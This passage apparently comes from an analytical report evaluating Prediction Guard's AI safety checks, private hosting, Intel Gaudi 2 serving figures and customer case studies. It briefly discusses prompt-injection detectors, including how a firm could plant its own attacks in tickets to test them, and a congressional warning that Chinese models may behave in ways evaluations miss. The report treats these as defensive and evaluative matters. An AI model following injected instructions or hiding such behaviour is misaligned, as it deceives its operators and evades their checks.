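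This is probably the least important of the four checks for the appliance firm, since a model drafting replies about dishwashers rarely swears unprompted. False alarms are more likely, for instance when a draft quotes an angry customer's complaint. The check also doesn't catch unfair refusals that are politely worded.

### The missing error rates

Prediction Guard does not appear to have published error rates for any of these checks. It describes its factuality models as "State Of The Art" but gives no figures. The Admin Console reports a "prompt injection refusal rate", but Prediction Guard says this measures how reliably the customer's language models resist attacks, not how often the detector is right.

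Published figures are available for other detectors. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard* reports that PIGuard caught 95.5% of attacks in one test and wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless prompts in another, though it marks the second figure for possible contamination. A buyer could not have relied on the 8.4%, because PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless text in one of Liu's agent tests.

Outsiders cannot freely test all of Prediction Guard's checks through the Open Platform for Enterprise AI (OPEA), a shared collection of software components. OPEA's *Trust and Safety with LLM* credits the company with the components for factuality and PII, and the company and Intel jointly with those that detect injections and toxicity. The injection component requires a key to Prediction Guard's service, according to OPEA's *Prompt Injection Detection Prediction Guard Microservice*, so a researcher needs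 the company's permission to use it. The toxicity component runs Intel's model by default, with Prediction Guard's as an option, according to OPEA's *Toxicity Detection Microservice*.

A customer can test the checks itself. The appliance firm could run 1,000 old tickets it knows are harmless through the injection check and count how many are flagged. If none were, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.3%. The firm could then write its own attacks, hide them in tickets and manuals, and see how many the check caught. To test the PII check, employees could mark the personal data in a few hundred tickets by hand and compare their marks with the check's results.

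In the Admin Console, the firm can set the PII, injection and toxicity policies to log events without blocking them, and review the logs for a few weeks before letting the policies block customers' requests. The factuality policy can only block, so the firm would have to call that check directly and record the scores itself.

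## Private hosting, Intel Gaudi and the reported results

If the appliance firm runs an open model on its own servers, no model maker receives Ruth's ticket. But the ticket still passes through a server that someone could break into, and that server runs a model and a lot of software made by other people.

### What private hosting leaves exposed

Whitenack pointed out in his 2024 World's Fair talk that an intruder could find prompts in the server's logs, memory and cache of recent requests. This is true whether the server is in a cloud or in the firm's own building.

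An attacker could also get malicious code onto the server by tampering with downloaded files. These include the software library needed to run an open model, the other packages that library relies on, and any code that comes with the model. Whitenack compared careless downloading to searching GitHub, a public collection of code, and automatically running whatever turned up.

He recommended that companies keep a registry of approved models from publishers they trust. Before loading a model, software should also compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and compare it with the approved value. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the company approved it. The check won't catch a model the company shouldn't have approved, and it is useless if an attacker can edit the list of approved hashes.

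The server also needs the same protection as any important company system, such as alerts about suspicious activity and tests in which experts try to break in. Whitenack added that security staff should watch the model files for changes. They should also watch the size of requests as well as the number, because a few requests for enormous outputs can tie up a server.

Whitenack said in 2024 that Prediction Guard's production model servers logged neither prompts nor completions, because the company did not want access to them. But if a model promises someone a free repair, the firm using it may need the prompt to find out why. Prediction Guard's later product includes an audit log. The company's *Secure AI deployment architecture for regulated enterprises* (2026) describes an international standard that calls for a replayable record of prompts and outputs, and presents the log as meeting it.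 The customer keeps the log on its own systems, where it could become the most valuable file for an intruder to steal.

Whitenack suggested protecting data in memory with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the data encrypted so that even the server's operator can't read it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, and its TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Before the firm's software sends a ticket, it can use attestation to verify that it is connected to a protected environment. Neither technology covers every component of a server, so a buyer should ask whether the protection extends to the processor that runs the model.

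Private hosting also doesn't stop employees from seeing each other's data. If a company loads all its documents into one pool, a support agent could ask about a colleague's salary and get an answer. Whitenack advised companies to search their databases with the permissions of the person asking, so that the model never receives anything that person isn't allowed to read.

An air-gapped network gives the strongest protection against leaks but takes the most work to run. The company says staff must carry updates in on signed physical media, test them on a few machines and keep the old version in case something breaks. Security fixes therefore arrive later. Prediction Guard's *Deploy Sovereign AI in any Mission Critical Environment* describes an optional outbound connection to the company's Admin Console for customers that stay connected. A firm that wants nothing to leave its network should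 make sure that connection is off.

### Chinese models in the registry

A registry's value depends on the choice of which publishers to trust. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned American companies about open models from China. Prediction Guard has offered several such models. Intel's *Scaling Prediction Guard's Privacy-Conserving LLM Platform*, an undated white paper, names DeepSeek among the models on the platform. Prediction Guard's *LLMs*, also undated, lists five models available through its API, including two Chinese ones: a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. An older list, Prediction Guard's *Model Options*, included a DeepSeek coding model and Yi-34B-Chat, which is also Chinese.

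Prediction Guard's pitch to government, *Sovereign AI built for security and scale*, has a different emphasis, promoting models from Meta, IBM, Google and OpenAI. Customers who run the platform themselves can register other models, so these lists don't show what any particular customer uses.

The warning partly supports Whitenack on privacy. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Private hosting can less easily address their other concerns. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. They also warned that anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another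 product without disclosing its origin.

A hash check doesn't help much with either problem. If the appliance firm downloads a DeepSeek model, a matching hash confirms that the file is exactly what DeepSeek published, which is little reassurance if the firm distrusts DeepSeek. If someone retrains and renames the model, its hash changes, and the new hash can't be used to identify the original.

Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' twelve recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Prediction Guard's product already generates such a bill of materials, which should help a contractor find a Qwen model registered under its real name but would not necessarily expose a disguised one. Replacing a model can also take longer than one might expect with a neutral layer between software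 and models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months, according to IANS.

For Ruth's ticket, the danger from a Chinese model is probably modest if an employee reads each draft and the model has no tool access. A coding model is riskier because a subtle flaw in its code could end up in the firm's own software, even on an air-gapped network.

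### Serving models on Gaudi 2

Private hosting also has to be fast and affordable, so Prediction Guard joined Intel Liftoff, a free programme that gives startups computing power and help from Intel's engineers. Whitenack told Intel that the programme was "critical for getting us where we are today".

The company moved its models to Gaudi 2 between July and September 2023, according to *How Prediction Guard Delivers Trustworthy AI on Intel Gaudi 2 AI Accelerators* by Wolf, an Intel marketing engineer. It spent the next seven months making them run faster. Intel describes it as the first company to serve paying customers from Gaudi 2 in Intel's cloud.

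When a customer sent several prompts together, Prediction Guard's software split them up, and a load balancer spread them over copies of the model on different Gaudi 2 processors. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a copy fits in the 96 gigabytes of memory on one processor.

Each copy handled prompts in batches. To generate a token, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve many prompts. The server therefore held incoming requests briefly so it could run them together. In Intel's sample code, the maximum delay is 100 milliseconds. At a busy time, the server could quickly batch Ruth's ticket with other requests, but at three in the morning the ticket might wait the maximum time and then run alone.

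The next step was to pad short prompts with filler tokens so that every batch had the same dimensions. Gaudi 2 runs best this way because a new shape can force its software to prepare the calculation again. If the server pads three prompts of 40, 180 and 500 tokens to 512 each, the processor handles 1,536 positions for 720 real tokens, so more than half are filler.

Prediction Guard later reduced this waste by sorting prompts into buckets of similar size and padding within each bucket, according to Wolf. With buckets of 64, 256 and 512 tokens, which are sizes chosen for illustration, the same prompts need far fewer positions:

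| Tokens in prompt | Positions, all padded to 512 | Positions, with buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 512 | 64 |
| 180 | 512 | 256 |
| 500 | 512 | 512 |
| Total: 720 | 1,536 | 832 |

The drawback is that the three prompts are now in different buckets and can't share a batch. Buckets work best when there are enough requests to fill each one.

A fixed length can also cause errors. One of Intel's code examples cuts off anything beyond the maximum. If the appliance firm put its warranty terms at the end of a long prompt, the model might never receive them.

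Finally, Prediction Guard tuned the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. Neural-Chat-7B, one of the models the company served, is based on Mistral 7B, whose cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 67 megabytes for a 512-token prompt. A larger cache allows more or longer requests at once, but it shares the processor's memory with the model. The company also adjusted the numerical precision on Intel's advice, though Intel's white paper does not specify the settings. Lower precision saves memory and time but can slightly change a model's answers.

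Sharing limited the privacy of Prediction Guard's hosted service. According to Intel, the version in Intel's cloud was multi-tenant, meaning that several customers used the same deployment. Their prompts could therefore have passed through the same processor, perhaps in the same batch. Customers with especially sensitive data could get their own deployment. From April 2024 Prediction Guard also used Cloudflare to protect its service from floods of traffic. Such services often decrypt traffic to inspect it, so Cloudflare may have been able to read customers' prompts.

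### The speed figures

The best-known result is that some models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, produced up to twice as much output on Gaudi 2 as on Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Prediction Guard measured this itself. In its case study, Intel attributes the figure to Prediction Guard as of 31 January 2024, says it does not audit third-party data and advises readers to check other sources.

Intel's accounts omit the prompt lengths, batch sizes, numerical precision and number of processors, as well as whether the A100s ran the same batching software. If Prediction Guard improved its software during the move, some of the gain came from those improvements and might have been possible on the A100s too. The result is plausible and was good news for a startup that had struggled to get enough processors from its previous provider, but it is not a fair test of the two chips.

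Wolf also reports that computing costs fell to a tenth of what they were on the earlier GPUs. If throughput only doubled, the hourly price must have fallen to a fifth. That could have happened in 2023, when Nvidia's GPUs were scarce and Intel wanted customers, but more of the saving would then have come from Intel's prices than from its chip's speed.

The other prominent figure is 174 milliseconds, the average time Neural-Chat-7B took to produce its first token. Intel compares this with 200 milliseconds to 3.68 seconds at other providers, measured with the LLMPerf benchmark. The fastest of them was only 26 milliseconds slower, which few people would notice. A closer server or lighter load could account for that difference, and Intel doesn't say where the test was run or under what load. Intel also made Neural-Chat-7B and trained it on Gaudi 2.

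The time to the first token matters for a chatbot that shows its answer as it writes, but much less for Ruth's reply. The factuality check needs a complete draft, so the firm has to wait for the last token and then for the check.

Intel cites three hackathons with more than 4,500 people in total as evidence that the system could handle many users. There were 1,000 students at a Purdue competition, 2,000 developers at an Intel event and 1,500 students at Stanford's TreeHacks. These round numbers look like attendance figures, and the events were separate, so the total does not show how many people used the system at once. Intel wrote that the system handled the load "seamlessly" but published no error rates or response times from the events.

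### After Gaudi

Even an accurate measurement from early 2024 would be of limited use to a buyer now, because Intel has changed direction. In January 2025 an Intel executive admitted that the company was not yet part of the cloud AI market "in a meaningful way" (Fortune, *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*, 2025). Intel still sold Gaudi 3 and supported Gaudi 2 in October 2026, but its plans centred on GPUs (Peddie, *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap*, 2026). The next of these is Crescent Island, which is designed for inference. One version can have up to 480 gigabytes of memory, five times as much as Gaudi 2 (Killian, *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, 2026).

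Intel also renamed the cloud service that ran Prediction Guard's models, calling it Intel Tiber AI Cloud, and presented it as a place for large-scale production work. CRN's *13 Major Intel Executive Hires, Exits And Other Moves Under Lip-Bu Tan* reports that the executive who had launched the service later left Intel. When a user called mmalam complained on Intel's forum that the old web address had stopped working, the reply gave a new address and offered PCs, GPUs and Xeon processors free for evaluation, but didn't mention Gaudi. An Intel page still offers Gaudi 2 servers on the service, but the page is undated, so it is unclear whether customers can still rent them.

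Prediction Guard's current *Kubernetes* installation guide recommends at least one supported Nvidia GPU on each machine, as does *Zero Dependency Binary*, its guide for single-machine installations. Both lists of supported chips include the A100, which the company had replaced with Gaudi 2, and neither includes Gaudi.

The company markets a broader range of hardware on its government page, which advertises GPUs, Intel's ordinary processors and "GPU alternatives". According to its August 2026 guide, the control plane needs no GPU, so the appliance firm could probably run it on ordinary servers and connect it to models elsewhere. If the firm wanted to use Gaudi, it should get written confirmation that Prediction Guard still supports the hardware.

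### What customers did with it

The most serious reported use is a tool for field medics made by the company SimWerx. A model writes advice based on a casualty's vital signs and passages from care guidelines, such as those on treating a haemorrhage or brain injury. The tool also answers questions and helps prioritise tasks. Prediction Guard supplies the models and checks the advice against reference documents. In Prediction Guard's *Fact-checked AI assistance for field medics*, SimWerx's product strategy lead, John Chapman, calls a slow response "unacceptable" and praises the system's contribution to timely decisions.

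This is good evidence that SimWerx built a product on the platform. The case study includes no error rate, no number of medics or patients, and no comparison with medics using the guidelines alone. At the World's Fair, Whitenack illustrated the tool with a hypothetical medic who had 16 casualties, not with a report from the field.

According to the case study, medics must be able to trust the tool's guidance "without exception", but no such tool can meet that standard. The factuality check could miss bad advice based on the wrong guideline or a wrongly entered blood pressure. Blocking a good answer could also be dangerous, because the medic would lose time. To show that the tool is safe, SimWerx would need to test it on realistic cases with known correct treatments and count both kinds of failure.

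There is less evidence for drafting forms from physicians' dictation. Intel calls it a "prime use case" but names no hospital and gives no figures for time saved or errors made.

At an Intel Liftoff hackathon, Prediction Guard worked with data from a hospice charity, extracting patients' details from transcripts of interviews with caregivers so that caregivers could fill in paperwork faster. Wirz reports in *Derisking LLMs for Enterprise* that the time to process a transcript fell from 20 minutes to less than one. This was on Intel's Data Center Max GPUs, not Gaudi 2.

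The 20-minute figure came from a prototype built with OpenAI's models, while the faster system used a fine-tuned model, one trained further for the task. The model, software and hardware all changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Wirz gives no accuracy figures for either system. If the faster one got more medications wrong, caregivers could lose the saved time correcting forms, or miss the mistakes.

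Wirz gives financial figures for two other customers at the same hackathon. Contango used the system to extract fertilizer bids from emails. The saving of about $2 million per company was a forecast, made while Contango was still arranging trials. Antique Candle Co., which appears to be the candle company owned by Whitenack's wife, used the system to extract five years of promotional offers and plan a flash sale. Wirz credits the resulting promotions with an extra $160,000 in revenue, but mixes simulated and actual results and doesn't explain what the sale would have earned without the tool.
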